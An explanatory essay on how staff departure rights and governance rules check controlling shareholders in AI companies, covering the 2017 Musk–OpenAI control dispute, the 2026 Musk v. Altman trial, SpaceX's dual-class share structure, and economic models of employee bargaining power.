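# Staff departure and other checks on controlling shareholders in AI companies

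## The 2017 OpenAI dispute over control and the ability to leave

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and most shares carry votes. Shareholders mainly use their votes to elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide who sits on the board, so directors who oppose a controlling shareholder risk being replaced.

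Staff don't get a shareholder's vote just by working at a company. But they can leave, and in a small company whose main asset is its researchers' knowledge, an owner may worry more about losing them than about anything a director could do. How much the owner worries depends partly on the staff's departure rights, meaning their legal and practical freedom to leave, keep what they have earned, speak, and work elsewhere. The stakes are unusual in AI companies because some of their leaders expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and whoever controlled the company would then control the AGI.

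In 2017, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main funder, wanted control of a new for-profit OpenAI. Two of his co-founders refused and explained why they did not think their freedom to resign would be enough of a safeguard.

### From a nonprofit to a company with shares

Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015 with several others, including Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman; and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had turned down very high pay at Google. OpenAI was a nonprofit, so it had no shares and nobody could own a majority of it. Musk provided much of its funding. He testified in 2026 that he had contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

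From the first day, the founders worried about losing staff. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer, and he proposed raising all salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages. Brockman later described giving the founding team a $100,000 raise and asking in return for a personal promise to ignore other offers. Musk wrote to the new staff that a company's output is "the vector sum of the people within it", a belief that gave him some reason to think that staff who can leave hold real power.

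By the summer of 2017 the founders were worrying about computing hardware as well. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman on 12 July that OpenAI had 55 staff and needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, which is a small sum by present standards but more than a charity could hope to raise. According to OpenAI's (2024) post about the dispute, Musk met his co-founders the next day and said that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step.

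### The terms

The next step was to create a for-profit company, which required deciding how to divide its shares, votes and board seats. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, control at the start, and the post of chief executive. Altman told the jury in 2026 that Musk had at one early point proposed taking 90% of the equity, DW reported.

Brockman and Sutskever explained what they wanted in a weekend conversation with Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. She wrote it up for Musk just after midnight on 28 August, adding that she was passing on their views, not arguing for them. They asked whether he really required absolute control, or whether there could be some "creative overrule provision" if everyone else disagreed with him, with "everyone" perhaps including a wider board as well as the three other founders. They did not mind him having a great deal of power if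 he put in the hours, or less power if he put in fewer, but they did not want him to have more control for less time. Zilis thought five to ten hours a week might have been enough for him to get nearly full control.

She reported that they would not compromise on one demand, an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Power over the company had to be distributed after an initial period of two to three years, regardless of what happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.

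A threat to resign works only while the person making it is still at the company. If Musk had fired the three, or if they had fallen ill or quit over something else in the first year, they could no longer have used that threat. The founders wanted a limit on his control that would work in their absence, and they wanted it in writing before the company existed.

Musk replied to Zilis seven minutes later. He said he found it very annoying and had had enough, and asked her to encourage them to go and start a company.

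The talks were still going on 4 September, when Brockman and Zilis texted about a version in which Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more, and the board would hold all the power. Zilis wondered what the shares would be for in that case. One of them said Musk had sounded nearly immovable on a stake of 50 to 60%. OpenAI attributes that remark to Zilis, while the email compilation attributes it to Brockman. Neither of them knew when or whether the arrangement would turn into an ordinary elected board.

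In an email to Sutskever early on 13 September, Musk proposed that he would appoint four directors, the other founders would have three seats, and he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He wrote that this would change quickly as new investors and independent directors joined and the board grew to twelve or perhaps sixteen, although any two sitting directors could block a newcomer. With sixteen directors, he would have a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable with. Two days later his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

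Musk's case for these terms is better than the word "control" suggests. He was offering to put in nearly all the money, and he expected his majority to shrink through dilution, as the company sold new shares and existing holders' percentages fell. He also wrote to Sutskever that, in his experience, a board of good, smart people behaves reasonably, and its decisions almost never come down to one pivotal vote. He added that if everyone else they had invited to join truly opposed them, they should probably lose.

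Both sides described much the same outcome, a company that no one person ran. Musk predicted that this would happen, but Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee.

### The exchange of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted without one. On 19 September they were weighing what they called their final commitment, which somehow involved a non-solicit agreement, a promise not to recruit colleagues away. But the next afternoon Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long email, signed by him and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept quiet about several serious concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

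The argument they put to Musk goes roughly like this:

1. The proposed structure gave him a path to sole and absolute control over AGI.
2. He had told them he did not want that. Yet in the negotiation he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also telling them that he hated being a chief executive.
3. They therefore expected him to keep his control once the company made real progress, whatever he intended in 2017.
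4. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company actually on track to AGI would be "much more important than any individual".
5. Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and they shared the fear. It made no sense to answer it with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, when other structures were available.

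Most of these points concern Musk's character and could be wrong about him, but the fourth is more general. If the founders could still have crippled the company by resigning just before AGI, Musk's control would have depended on keeping them content, and what he privately wanted would have mattered much less. Without that threat, only his own restraint would have limited his decisions.

The two positions do not contradict each other, because they concern different dates. In September 2017, OpenAI had 55 people on the payroll and rival laboratories were bidding for them, so the ability to leave may well have been the founders' strongest source of leverage. The founders claimed that this leverage would weaken as the company succeeded, which is when they would need it most. They offered no evidence for this, and there was hardly any to offer, since no company had been on track to AGI. But if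 they were right, it made sense to use their leverage before signing, to obtain a limit on control that would not depend on leverage later. Their email came close to doing that, though it was a day late and rather apologetic.

They also admitted in it that they had been so slow because they let the thought of a financial return two or three years off drive their decisions. Their equity looked good enough, so they had not pushed on control. They credited Altman with holding firm when they were ready to ignore the long-term question, and described him as a real counterbalance to Musk, which they admitted they were not. Any check that relies on key staff has this weakness, because the people with the most power to object may also have the most to gain by keeping quiet.

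Founders who left might also face hostility from Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that during the talks he invited the founders to check references with people who had worked closely with him. One of those people, whom it does not name, said he tended to vilify those who quit his companies.

Musk's argument about leaving survives only as his opponents reported it, in a single clause of their email. It is unclear from the messages whether he meant it as a considered view of how founders restrain an owner or said it offhand to reassure two nervous colleagues. He did not dispute the wording when he replied, but he did not engage with anything else in the email either.

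OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024 to rebut a lawsuit that Musk had brought against it, and it chose what to print around it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* explains that the correspondence also came out through the lawsuit itself. The court-document text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* matches OpenAI's version of the passage about leaving. There is a small difference nearby, where OpenAI's text has the founders considering a final commitment "even the non-solicit agreement" and the court text has "given the non-solicit agreement". The email's wording is about as well established as such evidence gets, but the conversations behind it are less certain.

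Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived, saying it was the final straw. He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Fifty-one minutes later he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

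According to the founders, Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. The best evidence that he believed this is that he then made his funding conditional on their commitment to stay.

### Who left

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. Later that day she told him that Altman had lost a good deal of trust in them and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

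According to OpenAI's 2026 account, Zilis said in early October that Musk wanted the guarantee to include two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some period, and a non-solicit agreement. These terms would have restricted the researchers' ability to leave but not Musk's. Brockman and Sutskever considered the proposal but never agreed to it. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough capital, and they noticed that nothing in the proposal would stop Musk from starting a competitor.

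Brockman's private notes from 6 November, which Musk's lawyers obtained and OpenAI then published at greater length, list the founders' options in order of preference: a for-profit company with an appropriate control structure, a nonprofit with a lot of funding, and quitting to do their own thing. Brockman wrote that they had a "great position of power" that could disappear very quickly, and that the true answer was that they wanted Musk out. The notes deserve more weight than most of what either side has published since, because they do not flatter Brockman and he was not writing for an audience.

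In the end, Musk left. He had pressed for OpenAI to merge into Tesla, his car company, where he promised a billion-dollar budget, but OpenAI says its team did not want to work there. At the end of January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and in February he resigned from the board, saying he would pursue AI at Tesla. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit, with no majority owner, the role Musk had wanted.

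The founders won the dispute over control without anyone carrying out a threat to resign. They withheld their agreement to a company that did not yet exist, which is much easier than removing a controlling shareholder from an existing one. Winning also hurt them, because Musk could withdraw too and had most of the money. Altman testified that Musk's departure affected OpenAI "up and down" and raised questions about whether it could get funding without him, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

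### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, a year after founding his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and much of it concerned the 2017 negotiation.

Brockman testified that Musk had wanted unilateral control. He said Musk at first seemed open to Altman as chief executive but ended by saying that people "needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Brockman also described an August 2017 meeting at which the others declined Musk's terms. He said Musk's mood changed, and when Musk got up and came round the table, Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him. Instead, Musk picked up a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had made and stormed out, according to the summary in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI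 lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026).

Musk's testimony was consistent with what he had written in 2017. He said that "initial control would make sense" if he was providing almost all the money, but that he would have lost control over time as more investors came in (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*). He offered Tesla, where he once held a majority and now has around 15%, as the precedent (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial pitting him*). He also told the jury that the co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible.

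The Tesla comparison has some merit, but a falling percentage is weak evidence of falling control, since Musk still runs Tesla. It also doesn't answer the founders' complaint that nothing obliged him to give up control. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. He also testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said he had not thought about it much but that maybe it should pass to his children. Altman is an interested witness and was recalling a conversation almost nine years old. Still, the refusal to sign is consistent with the messages, in which the founders ask for a binding date and Musk says what he expects to happen.

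At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had no problem with pitching jobs to OpenAI's people. The lawyer also pointed out that Musk had helped recruit the researcher Andrej Karpathy to Tesla. Musk, who in September 2017 had wanted a firm commitment from others at OpenAI to stay, answered that people should have the right to work where they want.

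On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the time limit was three years, that the verdict was advisory, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions on timing (The Decoder, 2026), so the court never decided whose account of 2017 was right. Even a ruling on the merits would have addressed control only indirectly, because Musk's claims concerned what Altman and Brockman owed to a charity, and the company he had wanted to control was never created.

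## How a shareholder gains and keeps control

Musk never got the company he wanted to control in 2017, but he now controls SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that also builds AI. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and first sold shares to the public on 12 June. American law requires a company to describe its rules of control to investors before it goes public, so the terms of his control are much clearer than they were in the OpenAI emails.

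### From votes to decisions

Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, set executive pay, issue new shares and approve major deals. A merger or a change to the company's charter usually needs a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval.

Shareholders usually vote on each board seat separately, so someone with 51% of the votes can fill every seat. Some companies limit this with cumulative voting, which lets a minority put all its votes behind one candidate. The charter described in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary version of its prospectus, prohibits cumulative voting. The majority holder also wins the votes on mergers and charter changes.

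Directors owe legal duties to the company, so a controlling shareholder can't simply give them orders, but may be able to replace them before the next annual election. At SpaceX, shareholders with enough votes can remove a director by written consent, without a reason, a meeting, or notice. Musk could therefore remove a director on the same day that they opposed him.

### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

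If every share has one vote, a shareholder needs more than half of them to guarantee a majority. A founder who needs outside money for many years can rarely keep that many. A dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others, lets the founder keep control with far fewer shares. Typically the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder keeps Class B shares with ten votes each.

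Suppose the controller owns all the Class B shares and no others, and they make up a fraction x of all the company's shares. They carry 10x votes for every share in the company, while the Class A shares carry 1 − x. The total is 10x + (1 − x), or 1 + 9x, so the controller's fraction of the votes is

10x / (1 + 9x).

The founder's share of the votes passes one half when 20x > 1 + 9x, or when x is greater than 1/11 (about 9.1%). A founder with a tenth of the shares has 53% of the votes, and one with a quarter has 77%.

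A founder with 100 ten-vote shares has 1,000 votes and keeps a majority until the company has sold 1,000 one-vote shares to other people. If the founder's shares had one vote each, the founder would lose the majority once the company had sold 100. With ten-vote shares, the dilution that Musk predicted at OpenAI would have taken ten times as many new shares.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is nearer the bottom of the range. Its 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual vote, put Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at about 61%, nearly all of it from ten-vote shares. By the formula, that corresponds to owning about 13.5% of the company. Zuckerberg now holds nearly all the ten-vote shares, but Facebook originally gave them to other early holders too, and his voting power grew as those investors sold, according to Wang and Binnie of Reuters. In structures like these,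 a ten-vote share generally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it. Each sale therefore gives the remaining ten-vote holders a larger fraction of the votes, and a founder who doesn't sell can gain control this way.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Published figures for Musk's voting power at SpaceX range from 79% to 85%, mostly because they use different dates and counting methods. The 79% comes from press reports in the spring, before SpaceX's filing was public. To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* gave 83.8%. The 3 June filing lists Musk's share of the votes as 85.1% before the listing, and afterwards as 82.4% on the cover and 84.4% in the ownership table. The table counts 350 million Class B shares that Musk has options to buy as if he already owned them, and it uses a share count from a month later.

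The cover figure is the better one. The final prospectus repeats it and gives a slightly lower figure, 82.3%, if the underwriters (the banks selling the shares) bought all the extra shares available to them, according to the orthogonal.info blog post *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). SpaceX (2026) confirmed that they did. An August filing put Musk's stake at 48.4% of the company on 30 June, this time counting the options, and his share of the votes at more than 82% since the listing, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). Without the options, he owns about 46% of the shares.

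Musk can vote some shares he hasn't yet earned. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are restricted and become fully his only if SpaceX meets certain conditions, which reportedly include a valuation of $7.5 trillion and a Mars colony of one million people. These shares already carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company.

Dilution is unlikely to end Musk's control of SpaceX. The company has about 7.5 billion Class A shares outstanding, and its charter authorises 36 billion. If it issued all of them and Musk sold none of his shares, he would still have about 57% of the votes. SpaceX can also issue up to 10 billion Class C shares, which carry no votes.

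Musk could also sell most of his shares and still choose most of the board. Besides having ten votes each, the Class B shares carry a separate right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a nine-seat board. This right lasts as long as any Class B share exists. Others own fewer than 500 million Class B shares, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. If the other holders kept theirs, Musk could have a majority of the class with less than 4% of all SpaceX shares. He can therefore control the board while owning less of the company than the formula's 9.1% threshold.

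A Class B share keeps its ten votes when it is transferred to a family member or under certain estate plans. SpaceX's charter would therefore let Musk leave control to his children, as Altman said Musk had suggested doing with OpenAI.

### Dismissal, lawsuits and proposals

In most controlled companies, the directors can dismiss the controlling chief executive without warning if they accept that they will soon lose their own seats. At SpaceX, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman, and he holds more than nine-tenths of the class. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie that this is not common, because boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive and controllers rely on their power to replace the board. Directors whom Musk chose would seldom try to dismiss him, so the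 rule would matter mainly if they ever concluded that he had to go.

Stock exchanges normally require a majority of a company's directors to be independent, meaning that they have no ties to management or the controlling shareholder that would compromise their judgement. Nasdaq exempts a company from this rule if one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company also doesn't need fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executive pay, and SpaceX told investors that it did not expect to have them. SpaceX's audit committee will review dealings worth more than $120,000 between the company and its insiders, but company policy approves some kinds in advance, including executive pay.

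Those dealings could be large. Musk also runs Tesla, which is working with SpaceX on AI and chip projects, and SpaceX's charter lets him compete with SpaceX or take business opportunities to his other companies. Shareholders who can't outvote a controller can usually sue one who enriches himself at their expense. But SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws use several recent options in Texas law that make suing harder.

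One option restricts derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. At SpaceX only a shareholder or group with at least 3% of the shares can bring one, and at the listing price 3% was worth about $53 billion. Three pension officials complained that probably only Musk could meet this requirement. Funds associated with the investor Antonio Gracias also meet it, with nearly 4%, but Gracias is a SpaceX director. Shareholders who meet the threshold must also prove that a director or officer breached a duty, and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

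Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote face a similar obstacle. They must hold a minimum stake for six months, which SpaceX's filing gives inconsistently as 3% of the voting shares in one passage and as either $1 million worth or 3% in another. A fairly small fund could meet the $1 million threshold. But the proposer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk hold about 18% in total, so nobody can meet this condition without soliciting him. The restrictions do not cover nominations for director, but Musk has enough votes to defeat any nominee.

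SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes first to the Texas Business Court, though many reports on the listing described the company as forcing shareholders into arbitration. This includes claims under the federal Securities Exchange Act, over which federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction. SpaceX believes shareholders can waive that jurisdiction, but concedes that its position is untested. If a court refuses, in a final ruling, to transfer a case to the Business Court, the case goes to arbitration in Houston, where private arbitrators decide it instead of a court. If a court then finds that it cannot compel arbitration, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.

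At every stage the bylaws rule out juries and class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. The ban on class actions probably matters more than the choice of forum, because a shareholder who has lost $2,000 to a misleading statement won't hire a lawyer without others to share the cost. *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), a column in Bloomberg Government, likewise concluded that SpaceX had recreated federal securities litigation in arbitration, except for the class action.

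### The investors' objections

Two groups of large investors asked SpaceX to change these terms before it listed. The first request, dated 13 May, came from the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, who together represent more than $1 trillion of assets. Their letter to Musk and two other executives, *Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026), called the reported structure the most favourable to management that any company had brought to American public markets at that scale.

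They wanted one vote per share. Failing that, they asked for a sunset rule, which would end special voting power on a set date or after a stated event, no more than seven years after the listing. They also asked SpaceX to drop Musk's protection from dismissal, the arbitration rule and the 3% threshold for derivative suits. They wanted a majority of independent directors on the board and separate people as chairman and chief executive. Any major deal with Musk's other companies would need approval from independent directors and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders. They had in mind deals like the purchase of xAI. Musk controlled both companies, the combined valuation was about $1.25 trillion, and, according to the letter, SpaceX had no independent committee of the kind that usually examines such deals.

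An investor who dislikes a company's terms can normally refuse to buy its shares. Levine and colleagues explained that their funds had largely given up that choice by holding much of their money in index funds, which buy whatever is in the index. They expected SpaceX to be so large that the main indices would almost certainly include it eventually. The funds' refusal to buy, like Brockman and Sutskever's threat to leave, stops working once the company is important enough.

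The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large asset owners, wrote on 9 June with more than a dozen co-signatories. It has supported one vote per share since it was founded in 1985. The detailed filing was available by then, and the Council's *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) adds an objection to Class B holders' separate right to elect 51% of the board. (The letter wrongly has Musk's share of the votes rising to 88.4% after the listing, which is roughly the share that all the Class B shares carry together.) The Council objected that investors would have almost no way to hold the board accountable, though it accepted that founder-led companies can create substantial value and did not doubt that SpaceX could raise money.

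The combination of terms bothered investors most. Many technology companies have dual-class shares, but their outside shareholders can usually still sue as a group or submit proposals to shareholder meetings. One investor told Reuters that SpaceX had closed "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door" at once, according to The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026).

The letters seem to have changed little. SpaceX's June filing, three weeks after the pension officials wrote, still had the terms they had objected to, and Musk's voting power in the final prospectus was the same. SpaceX disclosed the terms and still raised $85.7 billion in the listing, which is good evidence that investors will accept such terms to own part of the company. It is weaker evidence that they like the terms, because the listing offered only shares with one vote each.

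### The case for founder control

Musk has given two reasons for wanting this much power. In an X post in May 2026, he wrote that he needed to make sure SpaceX stayed focused on "making life multiplanetary", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Explains Why the SpaceX Board Must Be Powerless to Fire Him*. In July, he told The Economist that he needed to be able to focus on the long term, meaning five to ten years, according to an article carried by Webull, a share-trading platform.

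Shareholders who can remove a chief executive may do so after two bad years, which a ten-year project can easily have. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, names Warren Buffett and the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as people who used similar voting power to fund decade-long bets that succeeded. He adds that such power has also entrenched failure in many cases. These cases can't show whether such power helps companies overall, because nobody knows how the same companies would have done under ordinary voting.

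The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani make a more careful argument in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may believe that an unusual plan will earn more than investors could get elsewhere but be unable to persuade them, perhaps because the founder knows things that are hard to prove or because the two sides disagree about the future. Investors who can stop a good plan may do so while it still looks like a mistake. Control lets the founder carry on, and if the plan works, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. Investors can therefore reasonably agree to give up control in return for a part of those gains.

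Investors in this bargain accept that the founder may be wrong and impossible to stop, or may use control for private benefit. Goshen and Hamdani therefore want the law to preserve the founder's freedom to pursue the vision while protecting the other shareholders from self-dealing. The argument supports giving Musk the final say over whether SpaceX builds rockets for Mars or data centres in orbit. It gives much less support to a 3% threshold for derivative suits or a ban on class actions, because shareholders use those suits to challenge self-dealing and misleading statements.

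The founder's share of the company also matters. Musk has about 46% of SpaceX's shares, so if he destroys a billion dollars of its value, he loses about $460 million. On the same loss at Meta, Zuckerberg would lose about $135 million, and a founder at the 9.1% threshold would lose about $91 million. As the gap between votes and shares widens, the founder has less money at stake in being right. The argument is also only about what shareholders gain and lose. It leaves out harm to anyone else, which Brockman and Sutskever feared when they wrote to Musk about an AGI dictatorship.

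Musk's reasons don't obviously require permanent control. The seven-year sunset the funds asked for falls within the five to ten years he mentioned, and a ten-year sunset would cover that whole period. Building a city on Mars, the reason he gave in May, would take longer, so it supports a longer period of control than the reason he gave in July.

He asked for much less control at Tesla. In January 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes before building the company into a leader in AI and robotics. He said this would be enough for influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned", as Fortune (2025) quoted him. A quarter had also been his minimum in the OpenAI talks. The request was for an increase, since he held only about 13% of Tesla's shares, and he backed it with a threat, saying he would prefer to build products outside Tesla if he didn't get the votes. At SpaceX he kept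 the large majority of votes he already had.

SpaceX's prospectus warns investors that the company is highly dependent on Musk, but also that it relies on the knowledge and leadership of other key staff, and that none of its key employees has a fixed-term employment agreement. Several of xAI's founders had left before SpaceX bought it.

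## How the threat to leave restrains a leader

A controlling shareholder can choose the directors but can't force researchers to stay. A leader who expects a decision to make researchers quit may drop it before anyone resigns.

### The leader's calculation

Suppose a leader wants to do something that key staff oppose. Doing it would gain the leader B. There is a probability p that the staff would leave as a result, which would cost the leader L. The expected loss is pL, so the leader does better to give way when

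pL > B.

If B is 15, L is 40 and p is 0.5, the expected loss is 20, which is more than B, so the leader gives way. The units could be millions of dollars or anything else the leader values. With these values of B and L, the threat works whenever p is above 15/40, or 37.5%, so it can work even if staff are more likely to stay than leave. Because p is the leader's own estimate, staff who fully intend to leave will not restrain a leader who thinks they are bluffing. When the threat works, nobody resigns, so a low resignation rate is poor evidence that staff lack influence.

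The leader's third choice is to go ahead and pay the staff to stay. If raises costing 10 in total would keep everyone, the leader gains 15, pays 10, and is 5 better off than by giving way. The staff get more money, but their threat changes the decision only if paying them to stay would also cost more than B. The prospect of a financial return had a similar effect on Brockman and Sutskever in 2017. Staff who object on principle and would refuse the money restrain a leader more than equally valuable staff who would take it.

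Several things determine p and L. The staff must be hard to replace and have somewhere to go. They usually have to act together, and they have to learn of the decision in time. The leader also has to mind losing them.

### Staff who are hard to replace

A leader who can hire an equally good replacement tomorrow loses almost nothing when someone quits. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) shows how this affects bargaining power, using the example of a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one possible customer, a tycoon who values a gourmet cruise at 240. The chef must first spend 100 learning a cuisine that is useless anywhere else, and nobody can sign a binding contract about pay in advance. Plenty of other skippers are available.

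If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper has no bargaining power, because the chef and the tycoon can easily replace him. They split the 240 equally, and the chef's 120 more than covers the cost of learning the cuisine. If the skipper owns the yacht, the other two need his consent as well, and the 240 splits three ways. The chef would then get only 80, which doesn't cover the cost of learning the cuisine, and so never learns it. The skipper does the same job in both cases, so his bargaining power comes entirely from owning the yacht.

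Hart and Moore treat ownership as the right to exclude other people from an asset. An owner can't own the staff, but can decide who may use the things they need to be productive, which gives staff a reason to act partly in the owner's interest. In an AI company those things include computing hardware and trained models, which stay behind when a researcher leaves. But this control can also hurt the owner, because staff who expect to have little bargaining power later will put less effort into skills that only this company can use, and they can do that without resigning.

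Hart and Moore also point out that an employer can dismiss staff one at a time, whereas a customer of an outside firm must either keep or drop the whole firm. Staff who threaten to leave as a group put their employer closer to the customer's position, because the employer must keep all of them or lose all of them.

Most companies negotiate with many people who are each partly replaceable. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) starts from the fact that employment contracts can't fully commit either side, so any employee, or the firm, can reopen the terms. Suppose a company earns 80 with two researchers, 60 with one and nothing with none. The researchers have no other job offers, and in each negotiation the company and the researcher split the gain from agreement equally.

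With only one researcher, the company and the researcher would get 30 each. With two, each researcher earns w. The company keeps 80 − 2w if both stay and 30 if one quits, so it gains 50 − 2w by keeping a researcher. The researcher gains w by staying. Setting the two gains equal gives w = 16.7, and the company keeps 46.7.

Each researcher adds only 20 to what the company could earn with the other one alone, and half of that is 10. Each gets 16.7 because, if one resigned, the other could then demand 30. Wolinsky (1996), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts*, likewise found that an employee has power because quitting both removes the employee's own contribution and weakens the firm in bargaining with everyone who stays.

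If the researchers instead depend on each other, so that the company earns only 20 with one of them but still 80 with both, the same method gives each researcher 23.3 and the company 33.3. If they bargained as a single unit and split the 80 equally with the company, they would have 40 between them. That is more than the 33.3 they got in the earlier case, when one could largely stand in for the other, but less than the 46.7 they get here by bargaining separately. Acting together therefore helps staff who can cover for each other, but not staff who can each already stop most of the work. Stole and Zwiebel examined unionisation, along with cross-training and managerial hierarchy, in a companion paper.

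The equal pay in these examples depends on the rules of bargaining. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2019) showed in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* that workers who negotiate earlier in Stole and Zwiebel's original game gain more than those who negotiate later. The equal division comes from a different procedure, which Brügemann and colleagues call the Rolodex game. In a real dispute nobody agrees on a procedure beforehand, so the numbers are a much better guide to what gives staff power than to how staff would share the proceeds.

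### What one departure costs

The harm from losing someone is hard to measure because people often leave for reasons that would affect the company anyway, such as falling sales. Economists have avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths, which are unrelated to how the company was doing.

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to identify about 34,000 full-time workers who died before age 65. They left out anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. They compared each worker's firm with a similar firm where nobody had died. The firms had between 3 and 30 full-time staff.

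Replacing the workers who died seems to have been hard. The firms made only about 0.4 extra hires on average in the first year, whereas a firm that could replace people easily would hire someone at once and pay its other staff the same as before. The dead worker's full-time colleagues earned about €187 more that year, a rise of roughly 0.7%, and were slightly more likely to stay. Over five years the extra pay came to about €4,241 per firm, or 13% of the dead worker's annual salary.

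Jäger and colleagues used these responses and a model of hiring to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. Employer surveys typically put the cost of hiring and training at about a month's pay. The gap is plausible because surveys tend to leave out the months a newcomer spends learning the job. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more partly by working longer hours. Replacement costs were about twice as high where few local people did the same kind of work.

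The pay changes also fit the example of the two researchers. A resignation raises the remaining researcher's pay from 16.7 to 30 when one can stand in for the other, and lowers it from 23.3 to 10 when they depend on each other. In the German firms, the gains were largest among colleagues in the same broad occupation as the person who died. After a manager died, the pay of people in other occupations fell, although there were fewer of these deaths and the estimates are less precise.

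In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied inventors, whose work is closer to that of an AI researcher. They linked American patent and tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, then followed the co-inventors of both. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15%.

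Most of the loss came from work the surviving inventor could no longer do with the co-inventor who had died. Survivors' patent output fell by about 9% overall, but by only about 3% when Jaravel and colleagues excluded patents shared with that co-inventor. The losses were greater for pairs who had worked together a lot. Inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the person who died suffered no significant harm, and their patenting rose slightly.

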